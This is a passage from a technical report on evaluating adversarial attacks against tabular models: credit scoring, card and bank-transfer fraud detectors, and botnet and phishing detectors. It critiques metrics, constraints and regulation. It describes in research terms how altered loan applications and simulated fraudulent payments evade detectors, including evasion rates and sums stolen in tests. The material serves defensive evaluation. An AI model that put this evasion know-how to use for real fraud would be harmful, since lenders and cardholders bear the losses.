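| Constrained versions and A2PM | 65 | 13 |
| Unconstrained versions | 83 | 73 |

Discounting the invalid attacks made the model look much safer than it did when tested with valid ones. Silva and colleagues warn that a user could misjudge a model this way, and present the higher scores as an example.

Part of the gap arises because A2PM, the attack that follows patterns learned from data, appears only in the constrained group. It changed 89.2% of the predictions and produced all three results behind the score of 13. Without A2PM, the strongest constrained results would give a score of about 55.5, which is still well below 73 but far less alarming than 13.

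The score of 73 is also lower than it would be if AURORA adjusted the loss of accuracy. That loss was 81.07% for unconstrained HopSkipJump and accounts for nearly all of the 27 points deducted. With the adjustment, a model that lost four-fifths of its accuracy under attack would score almost 100.

Averaging over attacks can understate vulnerability, because an ineffective attack raises the average score. ZOO changed no predictions in any version, and leaving it out would lower the constrained average by roughly ten points. A real attacker would choose the best method available, so results from the strongest attacks are more useful for security.

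The constrained figures may be too low or too high. HopSkipJump's 42.9% could understate vulnerability because the attack applied the constraints only at the end. It could also overstate vulnerability because AURORA checks the one-hot columns but not the relation between them, so it would accept a UDP connection in the "reset" state, which exists only for TCP. With four features and a single model, the test demonstrates the scoring well but is weak evidence about intrusion detectors in general.

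### A reporting checklist

Most of these misreadings would be harder to make if papers included the four outcome counts from the first table, because readers could then calculate whichever score they prefer. Zeng and colleagues recommend reporting five numbers together: PR-AUC with and without the attack, the share of valid outputs, the number of valid prediction changes, and the filtered success rate. Papers should also report the number of records attacked.

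The size of the successful changes also matters. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, measures four aspects of it: proximity (the distance from the original), sparsity (how many features change), deviation (how unusual the altered record is for the dataset) and sensitivity (how far the attack moves features that normally vary little). In its tests, attacks with an L∞ limit succeeded more often than L2 attacks but made less realistic changes.

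Evaluators can check the scoring software by submitting unaltered records as if they were an attack's output. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* includes such an "identity attack" for comparison. This attack should produce no successes among records that the model classifies correctly, and every record should pass the validity check.

The checklist below is filled in for the 100 imaginary loans. It adds a second attack because the headline result should count a loan as vulnerable if any tested attack succeeds on it.

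| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Attacker and mutable fields | A loan applicant, who can change the amount, term and income |
| Attacker's knowledge | Features, constraints and the model's gradients |
| Constraints | The full list, with a tolerance of half a cent on the instalment; all held-out real loans pass |
| Records | 125 bad loans, of which the model already approved 25; 100 attacked |
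| Budget | L2 distance of at most 0.2 over numerical features scaled from 0 to 1; one change of term allowed |
| Attacks and their use of constraints | CAPGD with penalties and the instalment recalculated after every step; MoEvA2 with the instalment recalculated after every mutation |
| Effort | CAPGD: 100 iterations from each of two starting points; MoEvA2: 1,000 generations, with the success curve |
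| CAPGD outcomes | 12 valid and approved, 48 invalid and approved, 28 valid and rejected, 12 invalid and rejected |
| Treatment of invalid outputs | Failed attacks; the original loan counts as rejected |
| Valid successes by any attack | 33 of 100 loans |
| Accuracy on bad loans | 80% without an attack, 53.6% under the combined attacks |
| False alarms | The model rejects 15% of good loans |
| Size of successful changes | Median of two fields changed; median L2 distance of 0.11 |
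| Variation | 31 to 35 successes over five random seeds |
| Unaltered loans submitted as a check | No successes among the 100; all valid |

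## Testing credit-scoring models

The applicant in the checklist above can change the loan amount, the term and the stated income. The lender has no reason to doubt the amount and term, since the applicant chooses them, but whether it accepts a false income depends on what it checks. An evaluator of a credit model therefore has to find out where each field comes from before running any attack.

### Who supplies each field

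A credit bureau is a company that collects people's borrowing histories from lenders. A typical application combines its data with the applicant's own answers and the lender's calculations:

| Source | Typical fields | What an applicant can do |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant chooses it | Amount, term | Ask for a different loan |
| The applicant states it | Purpose, income without proof | Enter something false |
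| The lender verifies it | Income backed by payslips | Forge the proof or earn more |
| A credit bureau supplies it | Open accounts, card balances, missed payments | Borrow or repay, then wait for an update |
| The lender sets or calculates it | Rate, risk grade, instalment | Nothing directly |

Verification can make a field immutable for an attacker who only fills in the form, but it often only narrows the range of values the lender will accept. If the lender accepts a stated income up to 10% above the payslips, someone who earns 40,000 can still claim 44,000. The evaluator should then keep income mutable and add that upper limit as a constraint.

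Some lenders check only a sample of applications. Suppose 20 of the 33 successful attacks in the checklist need a false income, and the lender verifies 30% of incomes at random. It would catch about 6 of the 20, leaving about 27 successful attacks.

Other fields combine data from different sources. The debt-to-income ratio, for example, divides debt payments, which a bureau may supply, by income, which the applicant may state. With payments of 1,000 a month and an income of 40,000 a year, the ratio is 30%. Claiming an income of 43,000 lowers it to 27.9%. An attack that treats the ratio as a separate mutable feature could lower it to 10%, which would require the applicant to claim an income of 120,000.

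The Lending Club data include a column for whether the lender verified the borrower's income, so an evaluator can set the mask separately for each loan. This is an approximation, because a higher stated income might have prompted the lender to verify it.

### The overdraft system in Luxembourg

Ghamizi and colleagues tested a random forest that BGL BNP Paribas uses to assess overdraft requests. When a payment exceeds a customer's balance, the payment software calls the model, which either approves the overdraft or recommends that an employee reject it. The employee can overrule that recommendation. The bank trained the model on 275,000 requests, and it correctly classified 80% of another 125,000.

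The bank keeps its features and constraints secret, so the paper gives invented examples of similar complexity. An altered record must still describe an overdraft, so the payment must exceed the balance. An indebtedness rate must equal monthly repayments divided by monthly income, and a personal risk level must be a whole number from 1 to 10. The customer can't change the risk level, which the bank sets, or any feature that summarizes past behaviour.

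The Papernot attack flipped 75% of decisions but produced no valid records. Run through a surrogate network, PGD flipped 17.30% and Carlini–Wagner 80.00%, also with no valid records. Adding the constraints made the Papernot attack leave immutable features alone, check limits and update dependent features, but it still produced valid records for only 0.2% of requests, and none of those flipped the forest's decision.

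Their own attack, CoEvA2, is an evolutionary search and the forerunner of MoEvA2. It combines four objectives into one number to minimize:

fitness = 2f₁ + f₂ + 100f₃ + 1,000f₄

- f₁ is the forest's score for the correct class.
- f₂ is the L2 distance from the original request.
- f₃ is 1 divided by the overdraft amount, so larger overdrafts score better.
- f₄ is the average penalty for broken constraints.

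The weights reflect the bank's priorities, with validity first and the size of the potential loss second. The researchers attacked 4,000 requests that the forest had correctly rejected. For each, the search started from 40 versions with random values in the mutable features and ran for 10,000 generations. The test took about 24 days.

The researchers also removed objectives to see which ones mattered. The table gives the share of requests for which each version of the search succeeded. The last column counts only overdrafts above 1,000, the level they considered relevant.

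| Objectives | Valid | Misclassified | Both | Both, above 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 58.9% | 27.1% | 17.2% | 8.45% |
| Without distance | 0% | 31.18% | 0% | 0% |
| Without amount | 100% | 18.79% | 18.79% | 0% |
| Constraints only | 0% | 57.15% | 0% | 0% |

The search that optimised only for validity never produced a valid record, probably because its random starting points were too far from one. In the full search, the distance objective draws the search back towards the original record.

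The headline figure of 8.45% isn't comparable with the valid success rates in earlier sections, because it depends on the 1,000 threshold and the attack had no fixed perturbation budget. The paper also reports more than 13,000 valid adversarial examples, but these come from only about 340 requests. That is about 38 per request, nearly the whole final population of 40, so the examples are weak evidence of 13,000 separate weaknesses.

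The researchers retrained the forest on 4,000 of the adversarial examples, labelled as rejections. They then ran CoEvA2 against the new forest on 4,000 other requests, and it found no valid adversarial example. Rerunning the attack is a better test than replaying the old examples, but they tried only one attack. They also don't report the retrained forest's accuracy on ordinary requests, and a forest that rejected more people would also have stopped the attack. The researchers suggest running both forests and treating a request as suspicious if the old one approves it and the new one rejects it.

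Retraining does not always work this well. When Simonetto and colleagues retrained LCLD models on adversarial examples from the MoEvA2 attack, the attack's success rate fell from 41.51% to 3.90% on a random forest, but only from 97.48% to 85.20% on a neural network.

They also added features, each of which is 1 if exactly one of two existing features is at or above its average. A new constraint requires each added feature to match the two it is calculated from. This lowered the attack's success rate to 19.73% on the forest and 80.43% on the network. Part of the drop may occur because the search has to find the right value by chance. A real lender's software would calculate the new feature itself, so an applicant would satisfy the constraint automatically.

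### LCLD as a test bed

Most researchers can't get a bank's data, so they use LCLD, a dataset derived from Lending Club's loan records. Simonetto and colleagues turned Lending Club's 151 columns into 47 inputs. They dropped columns that had too many missing values or that a lender couldn't know when the borrower applied, then one-hot encoded the categorical ones. Their 2022 version has 94 boundary conditions, 19 immutable features, 3 linear relations and 7 non-linear ones, including the instalment formula.

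The 19 immutable features are those under Lending Club's control. FraudBench's mask is stricter because it also freezes credit-bureau data. If the mutable features here include credit-bureau data, some successful attacks require changes that nobody could make on an application form.

Freezing the interest rate has the opposite problem. A lender sets the rate partly by risk, so an applicant who claimed a higher income might have received a lower rate. An evaluator who knows the pricing rule could recalculate the rate along with the instalment.

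### Rejected applications or unpaid loans

According to the appendix of the LCLD paper, every record is a loan that Lending Club granted, labelled 1 if it was "charged off" (the lender wrote off the debt) and 0 if it was "fully paid". The main text instead describes the records as credit requests that the lender can accept or reject, and the attack as turning rejections into acceptances.

If class 1 did mean rejected applications, the model would imitate the lender's past decisions. A successful attack would show that an applicant the lender refused could have been approved. It would not show that the lender would lose money, because some refused applicants would have repaid.

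Under the appendix's definition, an attack succeeds if the model predicts repayment after someone alters the record of a loan that ended in default. This is closer to a financial loss. But the data contain no refused applicants, who may have the strongest reason to cheat, so the results don't show how many of them could get a loan. A predicted default also leads to a rejection only if the lender uses the model to decide on applications.

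The correct label for the altered loan may also be different. Suppose a borrower defaulted on a loan of 10,000 over 36 months, and the attack extends the term to 60 months. The monthly instalment falls from 332.14 to 222.44, which the borrower might have been able to pay.

The Luxembourg bank also labelled rejected overdrafts, using each customer's later transactions to estimate whether they would have repaid in time. The estimate can be wrong, since a refusal may change what the customer does next, but it lets the test cover people whom the bank turned away.

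### Peer-to-peer lending

In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) tested a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer on 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a peer-to-peer lending platform. They coded repaid loans as 1 and defaults as 0, the reverse of the coding in LCLD, so anyone reusing attack code has to check which label it treats as a default.

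They used four attacks:

- **FGSM** takes one gradient step of the full size allowed, here 0.1 on features scaled from 0 to 1.
- **PGD** takes 40 steps of 0.01 within the same limit.
- **DeepFool** repeatedly treats the model as linear and takes the smallest step that would cross the decision boundary. It has no budget.
- **Salt-and-pepper noise** pushes some values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories at random.

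The attacks could change income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance and card utilization (the share of the credit limit in use). The noise could also change the loan's purpose and the ZIP code.

The study ranks models by ROC AUC, the chance that a model rates a random repaid loan as safer than a random default. Guessing gives 0.5. Without special training, the three models scored 0.903 to 0.906 on clean data and 0.858 to 0.873 under attack.

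The researchers then replaced 20% of the training data with attacked records. The table shows the share of defaults that the transformer caught, averaged over five folds, and the share of good loans it wrongly flagged without an attack. PGD's results were within 0.1 points of FGSM's.

| Attacks in training | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Noise | Good loans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 65.9% | 60.2% | 73.9% | 15.7% |
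| FGSM | 68.8% | 92.7% | 68.7% | 67.1% | 11.5% |
| PGD | 71.0% | 95.0% | 70.6% | 69.2% | 12.8% |
| DeepFool | 73.9% | 72.7% | 72.7% | 72.1% | 14.5% |
| Noise | 75.0% | 65.9% | 59.2% | 73.0% | 15.5% |
| Mixed | 74.8% | 93.9% | 74.0% | 72.8% | 15.2% |

After FGSM training, the transformer caught 68.8% of unaltered defaults and 92.7% of those altered by FGSM, so the attack made defaults easier to detect. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that FGSM shifts the mutable features by a fixed amount, which the model learns to recognize. The model might not recognize shifts of different amounts.

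The lowest figure in each row is therefore a better guide to robustness. By that measure, mixed training raised the catch rate from 60.2% to 72.8%. This supports the study's recommendation to train on several attacks, though DeepFool training alone did almost as well, at 72.1%.

The clean ROC AUC of about 0.90 is suspicious, because the LCLD models reached only 0.72 on loans from the same company. Simonetto and colleagues warn that most prepared versions of the Lending Club data leak the outcome into the inputs. The ZIP code is one possible source of the leak here. Random noise, which can swap ZIP codes, lowered ROC AUC by at least 0.041 on these loans. In the study's repeat tests on loans from another platform, Prosper, which used the borrower's state instead of the ZIP code, the noise lowered it by at most 0.008. Retraining the models without ZIP codes would be a simple check. If the ZIP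 code does reveal the outcome, the gradient attacks were unlikely to succeed, because they couldn't change it.

On Prosper, clean ROC AUC was only 0.70 to 0.71, and the neural network was far more fragile. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under FGSM and to 0.545 under DeepFool, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. PGD training raised its score under PGD to 0.822, again well above its clean score of 0.703. Mixed training was again the most balanced, although training on FGSM or PGD alone gave the neural network higher scores under those attacks.

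The researchers acknowledge that their attacks do not fully account for feasibility constraints, borrowers' incentives or lenders' checks. The masks and category swaps prevent impossible one-hot values, but the attacks can still raise income without lowering the debt-to-income ratio, or halve a card balance without changing utilization. The researchers describe all four numerical features as self-reported, but lenders commonly get card balances and utilization from a credit bureau.

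The budget may also be very large. Incomes in the raw data go up to about 8.7 million, so a tenth of the range is about 870,000, more than 13 times the median income. The real limit may be lower because the researchers removed some outliers before scaling. For all these reasons, the catch rates measure how stable the models are under stylized changes and can't be read as valid success rates.

### Lying and becoming a better risk

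An applicant who earns 40,000 and claims 43,000 produces the same record as one who finds a job paying 43,000. Only the first has deceived the lender, but an attack on feature vectors represents both cases the same way.

| Change | Is the record true? | Does the risk fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Claim a higher income | No | No |
| Earn a higher income | Yes | Probably |
| Ask for a smaller loan | Yes | Probably |
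| Pay off a card with a friend's money, then borrow it back after approval | Yes | No |

If the risk really falls, approval may be the right decision, and counting it as a successful attack overstates the model's weakness. The card example is harder to classify. Every field is accurate on the day of the application, but the model uses low card debt as a sign of reliability, and the applicant has produced that sign without becoming more reliable.

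The same kind of search can help honest applicants by producing counterfactual explanations, which show a rejected applicant what changes would have led to approval. *PermuteAttack* (Hashemi and Fathi, 2020) draws on adversarial machine learning to explain and validate retail credit-scoring models. Advice to earn 3,000 more is useful if the lender verifies income, but if it doesn't, an applicant could use the figure to overstate their income on the form.

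An evaluator can separate the two cases with two tests. In a deception test, the attack can change only unverified claims and the original label stands, so every success is a model error. A second test can also allow changes to loan terms and bureau data, but the evaluator then needs evidence that each successful change leaves the risk of default as high as before. The overdraft study partly avoids this difficulty by favouring larger overdrafts, since borrowing more is unlikely to make a customer repay who otherwise wouldn't. Attacks on LCLD can succeed by reducing the amount requested, which makes their results harder to interpret.

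### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness or set their credit scores as high-risk. This category does not cover systems for detecting financial fraud or models that score only companies.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, technical safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for inputs designed to make the model err, and the article explicitly mentions adversarial examples. It sets no maximum success rate, perturbation budget or list of attacks, so a lender has to justify its own choice of tests.

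As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to credit scoring. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postponed the high-risk obligations and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for credit scoring and the other uses in the same annex.

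Technical standards could eventually make the duty more specific. Under the Act, a system that meets the EU's harmonized standards is presumed to comply, but the European Parliament lists only one, on quality management, as published by October 2026. The others for high-risk systems were still in development.

Lenders may not be able to delay testing their scoring models. IT Finanzmagazin's *Für den Bias-Test im Kreditscoring bleibt nur ein Jahr* (2026) reports that Isaca, an association of IT auditors, is urging lenders to test the models for bias now because retraining takes months. Testing for adversarial examples also takes time, and the run on the Luxembourg system took 24 days.

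## Testing transaction-fraud detectors

A loan applicant usually gets one decision, but someone with stolen card details can attempt many payments and learn from each response. Fraud is also much rarer than default. About 20% of the loans in LCLD are bad, but only 0.17% of the payments (492 of 284,807) are fraudulent in CCFD, the anonymized card dataset that Zeng and colleagues used as a control. Fraud detectors also score a payment largely on the card's earlier payments, so many of their features are calculated from that history rather than entered in a form.

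### Features computed from a card's history

Suppose a detector receives three features for each payment: the amount, the card's average payment so far that day, and its number of payments above 100 so far that day. The average and the count both include the current payment. A fraudster makes payments of 60, 120 and 300, and an attack lowers the second payment to 90.

| Payment | Amount | Average so far | Payments above 100 |
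|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Second | 120 → 90 | 90 → 75 | 1 → 0 |
| Third | 300 | 160 → 150 | 2 → 1 |

If the attack edited only the amount in the second row, that row would still have an average of 90 and a count of 1, which payments of 60 and 90 cannot produce. The third row changes too, although the third payment is unchanged, so altering one payment can affect how the detector classifies a later one. Moving a payment past midnight would also change which payments each row counts.

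Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, alter the raw payment and then update the detector's roughly 250 computed features. Some of these updates are simple arithmetic. For example, if the current payment falls from 100 to 50, the card's total for the last hour falls from 1,200 to 1,150. Working backwards from a chosen feature value to the payments behind it is much harder. To raise a card's 24-hour count from 5 to 12, an attacker would have to move seven other payments into that period, and each move would change the features of further rows. Exact recalculation is slow for some features, so Melo and colleagues train models to estimate the new values and drop the features that these models estimate badly.

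Altering the computed features directly is a weak test of a fraud detector. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) applied a simple gradient attack to such features. Of the altered frauds, 99.3% evaded a neural network, but only 16.1% evaded a random forest trained on the same data. Even the records that evaded detection may not correspond to any possible payment, and a bank customer can submit payments but cannot set an average directly.

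### Why accuracy misleads when fraud is rare

Recall is the share of frauds that a detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent. Carminati and colleagues measured both for six detectors on bank transfers, about 1% of which were fraudulent. These are three of them:

| Detector | Accuracy | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 96.2% | 70.9% |
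| Logistic regression | 98.9% | 46.2% | 34.1% |
| Banksealer | 98.4% | 11.5% | 8.5% |

A detector that never flagged anything would be about 99% accurate, which is better than two of these detectors. Banksealer was the system the bank used. The researchers kept the bank's settings for it but tuned the other detectors, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

Accuracy can also hide a successful attack. Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, used FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, against a logistic regression trained on the public card data. Accuracy stayed at 0.99 while recall fell from 0.92 to 0.56. The approximate counts behind these figures follow from the size of the test set, about 57,000 payments with 98 frauds:

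| | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 90 | 55 |
| Frauds missed | 8 | 43 |
| False alarms | 440 | 440 |
| Accuracy | 99.21% | 99.15% |
| Precision | 17% | 11% |

The attack changed the verdict on about 35 of 57,000 payments, too few to affect accuracy noticeably. The 440 false alarms are less than 1% of the legitimate payments, but there were about five for every fraud caught, which makes precision low. A precision–recall curve plots the trade-off between precision and the share of frauds caught at every decision threshold.

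Precision depends on how common fraud is, so it is only meaningful at a realistic fraud rate. In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) balanced their datasets so that half the payments were fraudulent. Their neural network had 97% precision and 90% recall on the card data. With the same error rates at the original fraud rate of 0.17%, its precision would be about 5%.

Melo and colleagues also sampled their data, keeping every card with a fraud but only 5% of the others. They report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate of 1%, a measure that depends much less on the share of fraud in the sample. Before any attack, their boosted-tree detector caught 58% of online frauds at that rate.

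### Why anonymised data cannot support a constraint test

To protect customers, the card dataset's publishers used principal component analysis (PCA) to replace the original columns with 28 weighted sums of them, V1 to V28. They left the time and amount unchanged.

To see why this matters, suppose there were only two original features, the amount a and the number of recent payments n, both standardized, and that PCA produced:

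V1 = 0.6a + 0.8n

V2 = 0.8a − 0.6n

If an attack raises V1 by 1 and leaves V2 alone, a has to rise by 0.6 and n by 0.8. A fraudster who controls only the amount can't do this, because changing a alters both V1 and V2. An evaluator who knew the weights could convert each altered record back into the original features and check it. The public dataset includes neither the weights nor the original column names, so outside researchers can't tell whether an altered record is possible or which columns a fraudster could influence.

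Fok and colleagues shifted each of the 28 columns by about 2.2 without checking whether the altered transactions were valid. Lunghi and colleagues chose at random which columns their attacker could control. Such tests can compare how sensitive models are to changes in their inputs, but they can't provide a valid success rate for attacks.

The *Foe for Fraud* attack may also have been faulty, because recall stayed at 0.56 however large the perturbation became. Fok and colleagues suggest that large changes may make frauds unrealistic and easier to detect. But a logistic regression scores each record from a weighted sum, with no separate check for realism, so large enough steps in the right direction should make it misclassify every fraud. Perhaps the gradient was numerically zero for the frauds that the model was most confident about, so the attack never changed them.

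### Bank transfers with real histories

A banking group gave Carminati and colleagues about a million online transfers, with personal details disguised but the meaning of each column preserved. The data contained no known frauds, so the researchers added synthetic ones designed with the bank's experts.

The simulated attacker has access to a victim's account, knows a month of its history and can freely choose only the amount and timing of new transfers. The attacker also trains a surrogate detector on other banking records and submits only transfers that the surrogate classifies as legitimate. The software adds each proposed transfer to the victim's history and recalculates the features, so the altered records are consistent with one another.

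The researchers tested three plans per victim: 20 transfers of €2,500, 10 of €10,000 or 5 of €15,000. The table's evasion rate is the share of submitted transfers that the detector missed. An attack counts as detected if the detector caught it at any point. The ranges cover the three plans when the attacker knows nothing about the detector.

| Detector | Evasion rate | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
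| Random forest | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Active learning (uses analysts' feedback) | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| XGBoost | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Neural network | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| Banksealer | 75–95% | 6–26% |
| Logistic regression | 98–100% | 0–5% |

Repeating a transfer increases the attacker's risk of being caught. The random forest missed 63% of the individual €2,500 transfers but still detected 93% of the attacks. Knowing the detector's features or its training data, but not both, made little difference. Across all the tests in which the attacker had incomplete knowledge, the evasion rate ranged from 45% to 100%, although the paper's abstract gives 60% as the minimum.

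The evasion rate can make the losses look larger than they were. It leaves out planned transfers that the surrogate rejected, and it averages over victims, so an account with one submitted transfer counts as much as an account with 20. With the €2,500 plan, the evasion rate against the random forest was 63%, but the attacker got €650,507 past it, or 16% of the €4 million they aimed to steal.

An attacker with full knowledge had an evasion rate of 100% by design, because they submitted only transfers that the detector had already passed. With the €15,000 plan, this attacker stole €7.7 million from accounts protected by the random forest, while an attacker with no knowledge stole €8.1 million. These results contradict Carminati and colleagues' treatment of the full-knowledge losses as an upper bound. The better-informed attacker avoided detection by making fewer transfers. The €8.1 million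 also includes transfers from victims whose accounts had triggered an alert, and a bank might have blocked some of those.

### Attacks that ignore the real threshold

Because fraud is rare, a model tends to give low scores to nearly everything, and developers often lower the decision threshold to compensate. Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, found that this alone can make standard attack software fail. They used versions of Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO that count any score below 0.5 as a success. Their model flagged everything above 0.192, so a record that scored 0.4 counted as a success but was still flagged. All three attacks had a success rate of 0% with the threshold at 0.5 and 100% with it at 0.192.

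The researchers also made the attacks round integer fields to whole numbers, restore valid one-hot encoding and leave uneditable fields unchanged. Before these corrections, 87.0% of the values HopSkipJump produced were unrealistic. The corrections don't enforce relations between fields.

The detailed figures come from 82 risky loan applications in the German Credit dataset, although Cartella and colleagues report similar results on the online payments in IEEE-CIS. The 100% success rate is also less impressive than it sounds, because the test did not limit how far the altered records could be from the originals, and two of the attacks normally start from a record that the model already accepts.

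The number of visible changes is more informative. The researchers assumed that a human reviewer would check 10 of the 20 fields, and they penalized the attack more for changing those. The final version of HopSkipJump still altered about five of those 10 fields per application, compared with about three for Boundary Attack and two for ZOO.

The researchers also submitted 44 altered frauds to a production system, which automatically accepted six (13.6%). With so few attempts, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 6% to 27%. Evidence from a production system is rare in this field, but they kept the details confidential, so readers can't judge how realistic the changes were.

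### Adding transactions to a sequence

An attack can also keep a client's history consistent by adding transactions at the end instead of changing past ones. Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, tested this on neural networks that read a client's transactions in order. The networks predicted the client's age group (in two datasets), whether the client would leave the bank, and whether the client would default on a loan. None of these tasks is fraud detection, so the results show only that such networks can be sensitive to a few recent transactions.

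The researchers trained a surrogate model on 35% of the data and the target model on the rest. Adding six transactions changed the prediction for 56% of clients in the default dataset. Adding four changed it for 53% and 81% of clients in the two age datasets and 54% in the client-churn dataset. The paper's formula counts every changed prediction, including those that corrected a mistake. When the surrogate and target had different network designs, the rate fell from 56% to 36% in the default dataset and from 81% to 20% in one age dataset, but rose in the other two.

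A separate model could recognize sequences altered by this attack with at least 99.1% accuracy, but half the sequences in that test were altered. If only one in 1,000 were, a detector that was 99% accurate on both altered and unaltered sequences would raise about ten false alarms for every true one.

### Learning from accepted and refused payments

Lunghi and colleagues model a fraudster who improves with practice. Their attack uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. Here, the reward is for getting a payment past the detector. Unlike an ordinary query attack, this one can't test inputs without consequences, because each attempt is a real fraud and the fraudster can also lose the card if a payment is refused.

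The table shows the average success rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 attempts on simulated payments. "No history" means the attacker neither knows nor controls the features computed from past use of the card and payment terminal.

| Detector | Attacker controls | 300 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | All features | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Random forest | No history | 24% | 25% | 28% |
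| Neural network | All features | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Neural network | No history | 80% | 93% | 97% |

The "no history" rows more closely resemble the situation of someone who has just bought a stolen card number. In that setting, the attack had only modest success against the random forest, which already missed 18% of ordinary frauds. The neural network missed 19% of ordinary frauds and 97% of those the attack learned to produce. Both models were 89% accurate on ordinary data, so a normal test would not have revealed that the neural network was more vulnerable to the attack.

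The attack can fail many times while it learns. When it controlled every feature, about 255 of its first 300 attempts against the random forest failed. Lunghi and colleagues say their attack is not ready for use against a real system, because it doesn't handle categorical fields, limits on how often someone can pay, or delayed responses.

In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) applied inverse reinforcement learning to real fraudulent payment sequences from Ant International, a payment company. This method infers from recorded behaviour which choices a person seems to prefer. In these sequences, the outcome of one payment influences the fraudster's next choice. Their system then generates new fraud sequences, using a fixed model based on the company's risk controls to supply the outcomes.

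Detectors trained with these sequences did better than those trained with the output of other generative methods. But the system imitates past fraudsters and does not search for a detector's weaknesses, so it doesn't show how a detector would cope with a new strategy.

### Reviewers, rules, retraining and profit

The studies disagree about whether an attack needs to fool human reviewers. Cartella and colleagues try to make altered records look ordinary to reviewers, whereas Lunghi and colleagues consider this unnecessary because reviewers see only the few payments that the system scores as most suspicious. Who is right probably depends on whether the bank also checks a sample of accepted payments. No study simulates reviewers' decisions. Carminati and colleagues assume that the bank can inspect 1% of transfers and catches every fraud among them, which is optimistic. *FraudFox* (Butler, Fan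 and Faloutsos, 2026) includes review in the detection problem. It describes a system at Amazon that decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators, given a limit on investigations or fraud losses.

Rule engines get even less attention. Lunghi and colleagues pair each model with a single rule, which refuses a payment if any feature's value is among the most extreme 10% for that feature. With 30 independent features, this rule would refuse about 96% of genuine payments. The attack's high success rates suggest that the software applied the rule only to features the attacker chose, but even then the rule is a poor substitute for a bank's rules.

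Banks often learn about a fraud only when the cardholder complains, perhaps weeks later. Until then, a missed fraud looks like a legitimate payment in the data. If the bank retrains on it, the model may learn to accept similar frauds. Paladini, Monti and colleagues warn that adversarial examples in the training set can degrade a model. Retraining on correctly labelled frauds, however, can make a successful attack stop working. The simulated attacks described here all target a fixed model, so they capture neither effect.

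An attack's success rate is also a poor measure of its profit. In tests by Carminati and colleagues, attacks on the random forest evaded detection at almost the same rate with €2,500 transfers (63%) as with €15,000 transfers (62%), but the attacks with the larger transfers stole 12 times as much.

Melo and colleagues replace the usual distance budget with a cost scale from 0 to 100, based on interviews with fraud experts, to account for the fraudster's expenses. For example, faking a location scores 4 and switching to a different stolen card scores 49. Depending on the attacker's cost budget, a random search got between 20% and 80% of frauds past the detector. Training on attacked payments prevented a performance drop of about 30% under moderate attacks but reduced performance on unaltered payments by 4% to 7%. The researchers describe their costs as illustrative, so a bank that reuses the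 method should estimate its own.

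## Whether a valid feature vector can exist as real traffic or a real web page

Monitoring software computes a botnet detector's input records from network traffic, and a phishing detector computes its features from a page's address and code. An attacker cannot edit these values directly, the way a fraudster can enter a different amount in a payment form. To get an altered record to the model, the attacker has to produce traffic or a page that yields those exact values. Sometimes no such traffic or page exists, even though the record satisfies every rule the evaluator wrote down.

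### Why feature extraction has no inverse

Suppose a record describes two connections on one port and gives a minimum of 100 bytes sent, a maximum of 500, a total of 700 and an average of 350. The record passes the usual check that the average lies between the minimum and the maximum. But the two connections must add up to 600 bytes, so no traffic can produce this record. An evaluator who notices this can add a rule for it, but can't be sure that no other rules are missing.

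Other records fit many different captures, so an attacker can't determine from the record alone which traffic to send. For example, if the smallest of four connections sent 100 bytes, the largest sent 500 and all four sent 1,200 in total, the other two may have sent 300 each, or 200 and 400.

Changing a real object also tends to change features that the attack meant to leave alone. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write the new feature vector as

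φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

Here z is the original object, x is its feature vector, T is the series of changes made to the object, and φ is the feature extraction. δ is the intended change to the features, and η contains the side effects. For example, δ might raise the bytes sent on a port by 10,000 and change nothing else. A packet holds at most 1,500 bytes, so this takes at least seven new packets, and η includes the resulting increase in the packet count.

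Side effects can raise or lower the model's score. Like a late repair, they may undo the misclassification if the attack stopped just past the decision threshold.

### What a real object must satisfy

Pierazzi and colleagues list four conditions for an attack on real objects:

| Condition | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The attacker can make the change | A botnet operator can add connections but can't delete them from the network's logs |
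| Preserved semantics | The object still does its job | A phishing page still collects passwords |
| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | The page still resembles the site it imitates |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives any clean-up before the model runs | A filter doesn't remove the added code as unused |

Constraints on a feature vector can express part of the first condition and very little of the other three. A phishing record with a plausible address length and number of links may describe a page that no longer works.

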